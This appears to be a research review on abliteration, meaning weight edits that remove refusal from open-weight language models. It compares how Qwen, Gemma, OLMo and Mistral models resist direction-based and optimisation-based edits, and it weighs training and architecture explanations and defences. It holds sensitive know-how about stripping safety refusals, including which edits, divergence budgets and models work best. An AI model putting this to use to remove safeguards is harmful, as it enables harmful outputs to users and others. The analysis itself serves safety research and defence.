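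Using the lowest figure for each model overstates how well the method works, because the best edit is chosen after the results are in. Comparing the same edit across all five models is a stricter test. The refined single-direction edit that did so well on Qwen2.5-32B left refusal rates of 3.6% on OLMo, 6.9% on Mistral Small and 13.8% on Qwen2.5-7B, but 45.2% on Gemma-2-27B. Small differences between these rates mean little, because when Young repeated his searches on two small models, the results typically varied by about 9 percentage points from run to run. That variation is unlikely to explain Gemma's much higher rate.

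These percentages may also be somewhat too low. In Xie and colleagues' comparison with human labels, WildGuard correctly classified 98% of the compliant responses but only 74% of the refusals. This was a strict test, because the human labellers counted any response without useful content as a refusal, including nonsense. Even so, the error would have to be far larger to account for the fall in refusal in the four easily edited models.

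### How widely the method works

The 2024 ablation experiment, which covered 13 models, adds Llama and Yi to the families in which deleting a direction sharply reduced refusal, and extends the range of sizes to 72 billion parameters. Together with Young's two studies, it brings the number of developers whose models showed this effect to at least six: Alibaba, Meta, Google, Mistral, the Allen Institute and 01.AI, which makes Yi. DeepSeek is a plausible seventh. Zephyr lacks a proper baseline, and would add little even with one because it was built from a Mistral model.

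Larger size doesn't seem to make refusal harder to remove. The larger of Young's two Qwen2.5 models is more than four times the size of the smaller, and it kept less refusal after the refined edit. He also cites a survey of 24 open models in which susceptibility varied from model to model but did not depend on size.

All of these models are now old. Zephyr dates from 2023, and the 2024 experiment could only include models released by the middle of that year. Qwen3-8B is the most recent of the eight models in the 2025 comparison, and Alibaba has since released Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8. All five of the older models in Young's release pairs also have successors that replaced them. The results are therefore good evidence about how developers taught models to refuse in 2023 and 2024, but weaker evidence about how they do it now.

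In that generation, the same general method, direction-based editing, substantially reduced refusal in nearly every family that researchers tested with a proper baseline. This would be surprising if each developer's training had produced a completely different kind of refusal.

The stricter claim, that a model should rarely refuse after such an edit, fails under default use. In the 2025 comparison, seven of the eight models still gave at least 16 refusals per 100 requests. The keyword count explains some of those refusals, but not the later results, where a judge labelled the responses and the plainest direction-based edit left between 20.6% and 73.8% of requests refused. In Qwen2.5-32B, OLMo-2-32B and Mistral-Small-2409, a better edit of the same class removed about nine-tenths of the remaining refusals, so they had remained largely because the plainest edit was weak. In Qwen2.5-7B, the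 best direction-based edit removed only about two-fifths of the remaining refusals, taking the rate from 20.6% to 12.2%. In Gemma-2-27B, no direction-based edit brought refusal below 45%, and the optimisation-based edit still left more than a quarter of requests refused.

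## Which families resisted, and did the resistance hold?

In 2026 the developer of an optimisation-based edit claimed that the usual kind of abliteration generally works on older models, but that on the latest generation "traditional directional ablation tends to be woefully inadequate". If he is right, model developers have changed how their models refuse since the 2024 experiment, or at least something that directional ablation depends on.

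He was presenting his own method as the remedy, so he had a stake in the claim. The comparison Young cites to support the claim covers one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and nobody had reviewed it. As far as Young knows, his own study of release pairs is the first independent test.

Young drew two predictions from the claim. The newer model in a family should still refuse more harmful requests than the older one after the same edit, and the optimisation-based edit should lose less of its effect on the newer model than direction-based edits do.

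### Five release pairs

Young took an older and a newer model from each of four families (Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral Small) and added a pair of small Qwen models. In the four main pairs, the newer model came out 9 to 23 months after the older one.

Young tested four edits on every model. Three were direction-based: a plain one that deletes a single direction, a refined version of it, and one that deletes several directions. The fourth was the developer's optimisation-based edit. For each combination of model and edit, a program tried about 100 versions, counting refusal phrases on 100 harmful requests and measuring KL divergence on 100 harmless ones. Young kept the version with the fewest refusals among those with a divergence of at most 0.1. He then gave the chosen model 972 harmful requests not used in the search and used WildGuard to judge the responses.

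The table shows the percentage of the 972 requests refused by the older model, then by the newer one.

| Pair | Unedited | Plain single-direction edit | Refined single-direction edit | Several directions | Optimisation-based edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3.8-27B | 76.8 → 89.9 | 47.4 → 74.3 | 3.9 → 14.0 | 42.7 → 38.0 | 6.1 → 40.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B → Gemma-4-31B | 88.3 → 89.3 | 73.8 → 90.1 | 45.2 → 40.4 | 65.2 → 67.8 | 26.6 → 0.6 |
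| OLMo-2-32B → Olmo-3.1-32B | 83.2 → 84.1 | 33.5 → 68.3 | 3.6 → 65.0 | 27.3 → 41.7 | 13.3 → 10.8 |
| Mistral-Small-2409 → Mistral-Small-3.2 | 55.7 → 73.6 | 32.8 → 28.5 | 6.9 → 4.0 | 3.7 → 7.2 | 4.9 → 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3.5-4B | 72.1 → 88.5 | 20.6 → 54.6 | 13.8 → 18.0 | 12.2 → 21.9 | 4.7 → 18.9 |

For each pair of models, we averaged the difference in refusal rates across the three direction-based edits. For example, the newer OLMo model refused 34.8, 61.4 and 14.4 percentage points more than the older one after these edits, an average of 36.9.

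| Pair | Change in the unedited models | Average change after direction-based edits | Change after the optimisation-based edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Small Qwen pair | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

**OLMo** fits the developer's account best. After the refined edit, OLMo-2-32B refused 3.6% of the requests and Olmo-3.1-32B refused 65.0%. The two models refused almost equally often before editing, so a higher starting point can't explain the difference. The optimisation-based edit worked about equally well on both. WildGuard is a slightly awkward judge here because the Allen Institute makes both it and OLMo, and trained both OLMo models partly on prompts from WildGuard's dataset. With a second judge, from Alibaba, the average rise was still 32.3 points.

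The **Qwen** results weakly support the first prediction and go against the second. The plain and refined edits left more refusal in the newer model, but the edit that deletes several directions left slightly less. The optimisation-based edit, which was expected to work best on new models, lost the most effectiveness. Qwen3.8-27B still refused 40.4% of requests after that edit, compared with 14.0% after the refined single-direction edit. The 40.4% may be partly due to chance, since a public copy that someone else made with the same method and default settings refused 26.4% of the same requests.

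**Gemma** was already hard to edit in 2024. No direction-based edit brought Gemma-2-27B's refusal rate below 45%, which is evidence against the idea that older models are easy to edit. Young cites two other reports that single-direction edits had little effect on Gemma 2, though a third study found that one worked on the smaller Gemma-2-9B.

The plain edit failed on Gemma-4-31B. The edited model refused 90.1% of the requests, compared with 89.3% for the unedited one. During the search, every version with a divergence below 3, thirty times the limit, still refused at least 98 of the 100 search requests. The optimisation-based edit left the same model refusing 0.6%, the lowest figure in the table, but Young's final copy slightly exceeded the divergence limit, at 0.107. Over whole responses, it also moved further from its original than any of the other 41 models in his main set.

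**Mistral Small** hardly changed after editing, even though the newer unedited model refused far more often than its predecessor.

In the **small Qwen pair**, the newer model refused more than the older one after every edit. This includes a fourth direction-based edit that Young ran only on these two models, which left refusal at 52.6% in the older model and 73.8% in the newer one. But the newer model also refused 16.4 points more before any editing, and the 14.2-point gap after the optimisation-based edit disappeared when Young repeated the searches.

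The strict form of the first prediction was that every edit would leave more refusal in the newer model of a pair, and none of the four main pairs met it. Direction-based edits left an average of 12.8 points more refusal in the newer model across the four pairs, with a 95% interval from −13.9 to +39.5. With so few pairs, the average is almost no help in predicting the result for a fifth family.

### Could luck in the search explain the changes?

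Each figure for the four main pairs comes from a single search. A second search on the same model would probably have produced a different version of the edit and left a different amount of refusal. Young estimated this variation by repeating all ten searches on the small Qwen pair, then checked which changes in the larger models were too big to be explained by it.

The answer depends on how the variation behaves. The simplest assumption is that it is equally large at every level of refusal, with a standard deviation of about 9.15 points for one search. An average change over three edits involves six searches, three on each model, and its standard deviation is

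9.15 × √(2/3) ≈ 7.5 points.

A 95% interval then extends about 1.96 × 7.5 ≈ 15 points either side of the estimate. OLMo's rise of 36.9 is far outside that range, while Qwen's 10.7 and Gemma's 4.7 are well within it. The optimisation-based edit has only one search per model, so there the margin is about

1.96 × 9.15 × √2 ≈ 25 points.

Qwen's rise of 34.4 exceeds it, and Gemma's fall of 26.0 only just does.

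But equal variation at every level is not very plausible. A model that refuses 4% of requests has little room to fall, while one that refuses 50% can move a long way in either direction. Young's alternative makes the standard deviation depend on the refusal rate p:

standard deviation ≈ 0.83 × p(1 − p).

For the optimisation-based edit on Qwen, p was 0.061 in the older model and 0.404 in the newer one. The formula gives standard deviations of 4.8 and 20.0 points, which combine to √(4.8² + 20.0²) ≈ 20.6. The margin becomes 1.96 × 20.6 ≈ 40 points, so the rise of 34.4 points now falls within it. Gemma's fall is also within the margin, since the older model's rate of 26.6% alone implies a margin of about 32 points.

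The same calculation for OLMo's six direction-based searches gives a margin of error of about 27 points, still well below 36.9. Young's intervals also account for the choice of test requests, which widens them only slightly. Of the changes in refusal between an older and a newer edited model, only OLMo's has an interval that excludes zero under both assumptions.

The two assumptions fit the ten repeated searches about equally well, so there is no good reason to prefer the one under which more findings hold. Even the OLMo result is uncertain, because the 0.83 is an estimate from ten pairs of searches on much smaller models. At the top of that estimate's plausible range, the interval for the OLMo rise would include zero.

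### Gemma and the malicious-code requests

Young took 772 of the test requests from four public collections. The other 200, which asked for malicious code, came from a set Young had compiled with a colleague.

After direction-based edits, the newer Gemma refused 49.3 points more of the code requests than the older one did, and 6.8 points fewer of the public requests. The overall figure is the weighted average:

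(200 × 49.3 + 772 × (−6.8)) / 972 ≈ +4.7.

A test that used only the public collections would therefore have found that Gemma had become slightly easier to edit, while one with more code requests would have found it much harder.

Part of the difference existed before any editing. The unedited Gemma-4-31B refused 27.0 points more of the code requests than Gemma-2-27B, and 5.7 points fewer of the public ones. After subtracting these differences, the newer model's refusal rate is about 22 points higher on the code requests and about 1 point lower on the public ones. The newer Gemma may well be harder to edit on one subject, but this is narrower than a general rise in resistance, and it depends on a set of requests that has not been peer reviewed.

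Gemma's average also includes the plain edit that failed. Without that edit, the average change over all 972 requests is −1.1 points instead of +4.7.

OLMo's result is steadier, with a rise of 45.2 points on the public requests and 4.8 on the code requests. The second rise is small partly because many edited models refused none of the code requests, which left little to compare.

### Allowing for a higher baseline

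After abliteration, a newer model may refuse more than an older one because its refusals are harder to remove or because it refused more before the edit. Young separates these two causes by subtracting the change in refusals between the unedited models from the change between the edited ones.

Mistral Small shows why this matters. The plain edit left the older model refusing 32.8% of the requests and the newer one 28.5%, a change of

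28.5 − 32.8 = −4.3 points.

On those figures the two models look about equally hard to edit. But the unedited models refused 55.7% and 73.6%, a change of

73.6 − 55.7 = +17.9 points.

The baseline-adjusted change is therefore

−4.3 − 17.9 = −22.2 points.

The edit lowered refusal by 22.9 points in the older model and 45.1 in the newer one. Mistral had made the newer model refuse more often, but the same kind of edit removed the extra refusals and many of the old ones.

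The subtraction can mislead when little refusal remains. The refined edit left the two Mistral models with refusal rates of 6.9% and 4.0%, and the adjusted change is −20.8 points. Nearly all of that change comes from the difference between the unedited models, so it doesn't show a large loss of resistance. The older model's refusal rate was only 55.7% before the edit, so it couldn't have fallen by more than 55.7 points.

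The share of a model's original refusals that survive the edit avoids this problem. After direction-based edits, that share was 43.4 percentage points higher in the newer OLMo than in the older one, with an interval from 25.7 to 61.1. In the small Qwen pair it was 13.5 points higher, but the interval included zero. In Qwen, Gemma and Mistral Small it changed by less than 7 points in either direction, which is within the variation between searches.

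Young added both adjustments after stating his predictions, so they are exploratory. But their results agree for OLMo, and they remove most of the apparent rise in Qwen. The Qwen models differed by 13.1 points before editing and by 10.7 after direction-based editing.

### What a larger budget did

All of these results apply to fixed limits on how many versions the program may try and how much divergence it may accept. Young also recorded which version the search would have chosen under a stricter and a looser divergence limit. The figures below are refusals per 100 search requests, counted by keyword.

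| Model and edit | Unedited | Limit 0.05 | Limit 0.1 | Limit 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, optimisation-based | 98 | 98 | 63 | 21 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2, refined single-direction | 98 | 60 | 13 | 4 |
| Gemma-4-31B, plain single-direction | 99 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, refined single-direction | 100 | 89 | 84 | 84 |

The optimisation-based edit appears to do nothing to Qwen3.8-27B under the strictest limit, but it removes nearly four-fifths of the refusals under the loosest. A researcher could therefore call the model resistant or vulnerable depending only on the limit. The keyword counts are rough (by the judge's count, the middle figure for Qwen was 40.4% on the held-out requests), but they are accurate enough to show a difference this large.

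In the two lower rows, by contrast, doubling the limit from 0.1 to 0.2 made no difference to the plain edit on Gemma-4-31B or the refined edit on Olmo-3.1-32B, so Young's choice of limit does not fully explain why these models resisted those edits.

### Public copies of the resistant models

Hobbyists work without Young's limits, and some removed refusals much more thoroughly than he did. He tested eight public edited copies of five of his models on the same 972 requests, and four refused less often than his own best version of the same model. The public copy of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7% of requests, compared with 10.8% for his best version. For Qwen3.8-27B, the figures were 1.4% and 14.0%.

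The four successful copies had changed more than Young's best versions. Over whole responses to harmless requests, they diverged from their originals by 0.085 to 0.151 on Young's second measure, compared with 0.042 to 0.060 for his best versions. The four copies' average scores on ability tests stayed within a point of the originals, so the extra change didn't obviously damage them.

Young treats his figures as an upper limit on how much refusal must remain after an edit. Every direction-based edit he tried left Olmo-3.1-32B refusing at least 41.7% of the test requests, but someone had already published a version that refused almost none.

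The low refusal rates of the public copies are strong evidence that these two models' refusals can be removed. But the rates don't show whether deleting a direction was enough, so they don't settle whether the developer was right about direction-based edits and are only weak evidence about the form the refusals took.

### A model that stopped looking resistant

Qwen2.5-7B was one of the two most resistant models in Young's 2025 comparison, but in 2026 a newer version of the same tool removed far more of its refusals. The two studies measured refusal rates with different requests and counting methods, so part of the improvement may not be real. The 2026 search records allow a closer comparison, because the program again counted refusal phrases on 100 requests from the collection Young used in 2025. The refined single-direction edit left 19 refusals with a divergence of at most 0.1, while the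 2025 edit left 42 with a divergence of 1.646. The two counts may not use exactly the same requests or phrases, but that seems unlikely to explain fewer than half the refusals at less than a tenth of the divergence.

### The 21 models that researchers tampered with

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Waterloo and the non-profit AI security group FAR.AI, tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. No model resisted all nine. For each pairing of model and attack, the researchers searched over 40 settings and took the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. They rated harmfulness from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were. Every model's highest harmfulness rating was above 0.74.

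The sample in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* is less varied than its description, 21 of the most popular open-weight models, suggests. All 21 come from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and have at most 8 billion parameters. Some are base models, which have been through only the first stage of training. Five are versions of a single Llama model, trained by other researchers to withstand attacks. Smaller trials on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B also succeeded, so the result probably isn't confined to small models. But the sample has no models from Gemma or OLMo, the two families in which Young found the clearest resistance to direction-based edits.

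More importantly, the study did not test abliteration, which deletes a refusal direction from the model's weights. Eight of the nine attacks were forms of fine-tuning, two of them on harmless data, and the ninth altered the model's internal representation of the input as it ran.

Fine-tuning can change the weights in any way that makes a model comply, so it should work whether refusal depends on one direction, on twenty or on something with no simple geometry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it removes refusal from 99% of models that have a single refusal direction and from 97% of models that don't. A success is then only 0.99 / 0.97 ≈ 1.02 times as likely if the model has a single direction. Even 21 independent successes would together be only about 1.5 times as likely, and these 21 were far from independent.

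In one of the five hardened Llama models, protection against one kind of attack did not extend to the other. Its makers had simulated removing the refusal direction during training so that the model would learn to refuse without it. Young cites a result in which this method cut the success rate of such removal on Llama-3-8B from 53% to 10%, but Hossain and colleagues still managed to tamper with the hardened model. A developer would need both results to judge how robust its refusals are.

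### Resistant to which edit, at what budget?

A claim of resistance means little unless it specifies the model, the edit and the budget. Olmo-3.1-32B resisted the refined single-direction edit when a program had 100 tries and a divergence limit of 0.1. The optimisation-based edit reduced its refusals to 10.8% under the same budget, and a hobbyist working outside that budget reduced them to 0.7%.

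Young's searches also used little compute. On one data-centre graphics processor, those on the larger models took a median of 18 minutes for a direction-based edit and 81 minutes for the optimisation-based edit. An attacker could use many times that. More tries alone might not help much, since 34 of his 42 main searches had reached their final refusal count by the 75th try, but an attacker could also accept more divergence or change methods.

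The results still count against the strong claim that direction-based editing removes refusal in every model. In Olmo-3.1-32B and both Gemma models, every direction-based edit in the main comparison left at least 40% of requests refused, while the optimisation-based edit left far fewer. This pattern would be expected if refusal can be removed but direction-based edits miss it. However, Young ran each optimisation search only once, and both families have normalisation layers that can weaken a direction-based edit whatever form refusal takes. The three models are therefore good evidence that direction-based edits can fail where another edit succeeds, but much weaker evidence that these models refuse in a different way.

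## Can training or architecture explain the differences?

Direction-based edits that nearly eliminated refusals in Mistral Small left Olmo-3.1-32B and both Gemma models refusing many requests. These models differ in both training and architecture, so either could explain the difference. Some researchers have looked for the cause by applying the same edit to many finished models. Others have changed one part of a small model's training and then edited the result. The comparisons of finished models cover a far wider range of models, but only the training experiments can separate one cause from another.

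### One edit on 24 models

Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*. They work for Cracken AI, a security company that wants models to help with authorised hacking, so they have an interest in showing that editing works, but no obvious stake in which training method makes models most resistant to it. They applied one direction-based edit, at six fixed intensities, to 24 open-weight models ranging from 0.6 billion to about a trillion parameters, and measured how far refusal fell on 360 harmful requests.

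The results varied widely. Hadetskyi and colleagues describe Mistral-Large and GLM-4.7, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, as fully resistant, but say that Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 "collapsed" on every kind of request. Size did not predict the outcome. Refusal fell by 22.8 percentage points in Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, and not at all in Mistral-Large, which has 123 billion. It fell by 38.9 points in Qwen3-8B and by 1.4 in Qwen3-14B.

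Hadetskyi and colleagues report that the type of safety training and the architecture most reliably predict how much refusal a model loses. Models trained with DPO, as Zephyr was, lost the most, with a median fall of about 30 points. Models trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) lost only 5 to 8 points. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to one prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

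These summaries don't fit all of the data from Hadetskyi and colleagues. They sort the models into three tiers of susceptibility and place both the "fully resistant" GLM-4.7 and the "collapsed" Maverick in the middle one. Refusal in the 27B Gemma fell by only about 13 points. The range for the GRPO group can't be 5 to 8 points either, because the group includes both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Some of the mismatches may arise because the researchers sometimes measure the fall in refusal over all requests and sometimes over cybercrime requests alone.

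The tiers at least cover every model. This table sorts them by the training method that Hadetskyi and colleagues list. (They count ten developers, but their inventory has nine.)

| Listed training method | Developers | High susceptibility | Partial | Resistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, without PPO | Microsoft, Allen Institute | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| DPO with PPO, a form of reinforcement learning | Meta | 3 | 2 | 1 |
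| GRPO | Alibaba | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Google's own combination | Google | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek, Moonshot | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Zhipu | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Undisclosed | Mistral | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Each developer appears under only one training method, and five of the seven methods are each represented by only one developer. All six GRPO models are Alibaba's Qwen3, so a low figure for GRPO could reflect the method or Alibaba's data, architecture or style of refusal. No analysis of these 24 models could separate those explanations.

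The groups are also tiny. All three models listed under DPO without PPO are in the most susceptible tier, but so are half of all the models. If training made no difference, three models picked at random would all be in that tier with probability

12/24 × 11/23 × 10/22 ≈ 0.11,

or about one time in nine. The three models from DeepSeek and Moonshot are all there too, and their developers used reinforcement learning, so it can't be a reliable protection.

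Differences between models from the same developer are even harder to explain by training method. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B share a generation, a basic design and a listed training method, yet refusal fell by 38.9 points in one and hardly at all in the other. Google's three Gemma 3 models also share a method, but their refusal fell by between about 13 and about 48 points.

The measurements add further doubt. Hadetskyi and colleagues measured refusal by counting keywords, which can be much less accurate for some edited models than for others. They ranked models by how much refusal fell, without adjusting for how much each model refused before editing. Qwen3-0.6B, for example, refused too little beforehand for a small fall to mean much. They also estimated each direction from requests about computer security but tested it on six subjects, so a small fall could mean only that the direction worked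 poorly on the other subjects.

Mistral's models show how much the tiers depend on the edit. Hadetskyi and colleagues' edit reduced refusal by less than one point in both, but a different direction-based edit, in Young's study of release pairs, reduced it from 73.6% to 4.0% in a close relative, Mistral-Small-3.2. Hadetskyi and colleagues acknowledge that other tools can remove refusal from Mistral-Large. In a separate check on nine models, changing one setting of their own edit altered the fall in refusal by up to about 70 points, roughly three times the gap they report between DPO and GRPO. Their comparison is good evidence that a fixed edit works very unevenly across models, but it gives little reason to attribute the differences to training rather than to the developer, the architecture or a poor fit between edit and model.

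### Refusals that all begin alike

In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) changed only the training of a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, keeping the developer, size and architecture fixed. The hypothesis was that refusal is easy to ablate because nearly all the refusals in the training data begin the same way. If most of them start with "I'm sorry", the first token is the same whether the request was about a bomb or a forged cheque.

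To see why that might matter, consider how training teaches the model to produce a particular first token. The model's output layer has a vector w for every token, and a token becomes more likely as the final activation moves towards its vector. For one example, the gradient (the direction in which the training error grows fastest) at the last layer is

g = Wp − w_r.

Here w_r is the vector of the correct first token, and Wp is the average of all the tokens' vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities for them. Training pushes the activation against the gradient, and so towards w_r. If the refusals of a thousand different requests all start with "I", every push contains the same w_r. The model may then learn one shared shift for all harmful requests, which a difference of means would pick up.

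Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank. Stack the pushes into a matrix M, with one row for each example. A standard decomposition splits M into perpendicular directions with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from strongest to weakest. The stable rank is the total squared strength divided by the squared strength of the strongest direction:

sr(M) = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁².

It equals 1 if every row lies along one line and 5 if five directions are equally strong. Strengths of 3, 1 and 1 give (9 + 1 + 1)/9 ≈ 1.2, so two weak extra directions raise it only slightly above 1.

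For the opening tokens themselves, Labunets proves a simple lemma. Represent each refusal by a row with a 1 in the column for its first token and a 0 everywhere else. The squared strengths are then the numbers of refusals with each opening. For N refusals,

sr = N / (number with the commonest opening) = 1 / (share of the commonest opening).

If refusals are split equally among five openings, the stable rank is 1/0.2 = 5. If 80 of 100 refusals open identically, it is 1/0.8 = 1.25, whether the other 20 share one opening or have 20 different ones. A developer who adds a few unusual refusals to a uniform collection therefore barely changes its stable rank.

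The lemma is about the training text, whose effect still has to reach the model's middle layers, where ablation worked best in this model. The model's own predictions and the output layer can weaken or distort that effect on the way. To test this link, Labunets paired 80 harmful prompts with refusals, varied the number of different refusal openings from one to 16, and computed the gradients without training the model. The stable rank in a middle layer generally rose with the number of openings, but it ranged from half to nearly twice the lemma's value, so the lemma is a rough guide to what happens inside the model.

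Labunets tested the hypothesis more directly by fine-tuning separate copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. Each copy learned refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings, used in nearly equal numbers. For the main comparison, Labunets stopped training each copy once it refused about 60% of the questions, then deleted its refusal direction. The copies that had learned more openings had activations with a higher stable rank, and deleting the direction removed less of their refusal.

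For two of the copies, Labunets also tracked the effect of deleting the direction throughout training. Refusal fell by at most 55 percentage points with eight openings and at most 37.5 with 16. The lemma gives stable ranks of 40/5 = 8 and 40/3 ≈ 13.3, respectively, so it predicts a smaller drop with 16 openings, as observed. But on 40 questions, the two peaks differ by only seven questions (22 against 15). Even with 16 openings, deleting one direction stopped many refusals.

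Whether this carries over to large models is unknown. Labunets used one small model and trained it to refuse questions that nobody would normally refuse. The analysis covers only fine-tuning on example refusals, not DPO or reinforcement learning. Labunets also estimated each direction from the same prompts used to test it, which favours the attacker, and deleted only one direction at a time. A model whose refusal is spread over five directions may keep refusing when one is deleted but stop when all five are. Labunets thinks varied openings are unlikely to be a complete defence.

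The same work also offers a small check on the claim about DPO, because the Allen Institute publishes this model at several stages of training. Before safety training, the model had little refusal to delete. After fine-tuning on examples, it refused nearly all of 60 harmful prompts and had a working refusal direction. That direction changed little through DPO and the reinforcement learning that followed, but deleting it removed far more refusal after DPO than before.

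This fits the idea that DPO makes refusal easier to ablate, and the developer, size and architecture are the same across the stages. The support is weak, though, because the stages also differ in their data and in how long the model had trained. The later reinforcement learning left the model about as vulnerable as before, which counts against the idea that reinforcement learning generally protects refusal.

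### Safety in the first stage of training

Developers can also build safety into the first stage of training instead of leaving it all to the second. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) tested versions of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, that differed only in their training data. They used different combinations of filtering to keep only safe text, rewriting unsafe passages as educational or cautionary ones, tagging harmful content, and adding example refusals.

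They gave each version 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, before and after deleting a direction from its activations. This removes a direction in the same way as abliteration, which strictly means editing the weights rather than the running model. ChatGPT-5 judged the responses, and its labels correlated at about 0.98 with human labels on a small sample.

The version with all four ingredients resisted the edit best and still refused most of the harmful prompts afterward. The version with only filtered and rewritten text refused more harmful prompts than any other before the edit, but lost many of those refusals. Adding either tags or example refusals to that version made it more resistant. Even among models of the same size and design, then, a high refusal rate before the edit did not always mean strong resistance to it.

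The experiment by Agnihotri and colleagues doesn't support their conclusion, repeated by Hadetskyi and colleagues, that training on refusals alone is the most fragile approach. None of the specially trained versions had refusals as its only safety ingredient, and the edit did less damage where the researchers added refusals.

The way they found the direction has a more basic problem. They say they first subtracted the harmful average from every harmful activation and the harmless average from every harmless one, then took the direction in which the remaining activations varied most. In the earlier example, the subtraction moves both averages, (5, 5) and (2, 1), to (0, 0), which removes the difference between them. This leaves only the variation among harmful requests and among harmless ones, which may have little to do with refusing.

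The direction that Agnihotri and colleagues deleted must often have had some connection with refusal, because deleting it lowered refusal in several models, including GLM-4 and Llama-3.3. Where a version kept refusing, its training may have spread refusal widely, as they propose, or the method may have missed the relevant direction. The same doubt applies to their report that Qwen3 lost no refusal, because Hadetskyi and colleagues measured a fall of 38.9 points in Qwen3-8B.

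### Training a model to withstand the edit

Young summarises attempts to train models to keep refusing after their refusal direction is removed. One group fine-tuned models on extended refusals, which spread the signal to refuse over many tokens instead of the first few. Abliteration then lowered refusal by at most 10%, compared with 70–80% in models without this training. Another group randomly deleted the refusal direction during fine-tuning, so the model had to learn to refuse without it. This cut the attack's success by about 95%.

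These experiments are much better evidence about training than the survey of 24 models, because they compare a model with and without the extra training and keep its architecture the same. They show that training alone can make a direction-based edit fail, but not that Alibaba, Google or the Allen Institute used similar training on the models that resisted.

They also do not establish that a hardened model stores refusal along more directions. Young cites one study in which adversarial safety training moved a 7-billion-parameter model's refusal to an earlier layer but left it concentrated in a few dimensions. In another, the defenders planted decoy directions that distorted the estimate of the refusal direction, and the success rate of an automated attack on Llama-3-8B fell from 88.7% to 18%. The edit failed there because it deleted the wrong direction, but someone who saw only the failure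 could not tell whether the cause was a decoy or a refusal mechanism with many dimensions.

These defences may also weaken when the attack changes. The Llama model trained with a simulated loss of its refusal direction still failed to withstand other kinds of tampering by Hossain and colleagues. Conversely, Young found that several defences designed to stop harmful fine-tuning did little against abliteration of Llama-3.1-8B. An attacker who could choose the best of 96 simple edits succeeded 79–98% of the time against the defended models, compared with 99% against the undefended one. That result doesn't cover extended refusals or training with the direction deleted, but it is a reason not to rely on a defence tested only against the attack it was built for. An optimisation-based edit is an obvious next test because it never estimates the direction that these defences protect or disguise.

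### Models made of many experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a small router sends each token through only a few of them. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters but uses roughly 32 billion for each token. A model whose layers aren't divided into experts is called dense.

Hadetskyi and colleagues conjecture that mixture-of-experts models resist editing because refusal is spread across the experts, so some can make up for what the edit removes from others. This is plausible, but having many experts isn't enough by itself. All the experts add their output to the same residual stream, so an edit that removed a direction from every expert's output would stop them all from writing it there. The experts could compensate only if the edit missed some of them or if they conveyed refusal along another direction.

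The survey gives little support to the idea that mixture-of-experts architecture explains the differences. Four of its nine mixture-of-experts models (44%) are in the most susceptible tier, compared with eight of its 15 dense models (53%). Two mixture-of-experts models (22%) and three dense models (20%) are in the resistant tier. Hadetskyi and colleagues report a somewhat higher median fall in refusals for dense models, but they add that the two groups overlap substantially.

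Most of the very large models are also mixtures of experts, so the effects of size and design are hard to separate. The fairest comparison in the survey is probably between two Qwen3 models of similar total size, a mixture of experts with 30 billion parameters and a dense model with 32 billion. Both are in the middle tier. The two largest models, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, are mixtures of experts and are highly susceptible.

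### Normalisation after a module

Another architectural explanation is better supported, because the effect can be predicted mathematically and Young ran a control for it. A direction-based edit changes the weights of the modules inside each layer so that their output has no component along the refusal direction. But in Gemma-2, Gemma-4 and both OLMo models, that output passes through a normalisation step before it joins the residual stream.

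That step rescales the whole output to a standard size and then multiplies each entry by a factor of its own, which the model learned in training. Rescaling everything equally would not interfere with the edit, but unequal factors do. Suppose the refusal direction is r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and the edited module's output is (0.8, −0.6). The output has no component along r̂, because

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = 0.

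If the normalisation step doubles the first entry and leaves the second alone, the output becomes (1.6, −0.6), and now

0.6 × 1.6 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = 0.48.

Part of the deleted direction returns. This would happen however many directions the model's refusal had, so it can make a model seem to refuse in an unusual way when only its architecture differs.

Normalisation after a module doesn't make a model resistant on its own. OLMo-2-32B has this step, but it refused only 3.6% of the harmful requests after the refined single-direction edit. The release pairs otherwise fit this explanation well. The other three larger models with the step refused at least 40.4% of the requests, while the four without it refused at most 14.0%. However, these eight models come from only four families.

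Young repeated the refined edit on the four affected models, adjusting it to account for the normalisation. The table shows the percentage of requests each model refused afterwards.

| Model | Refined edit | Refined edit, allowing for normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 45.2 | 41.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 40.4 | 20.5 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 65.0 | 57.5 |

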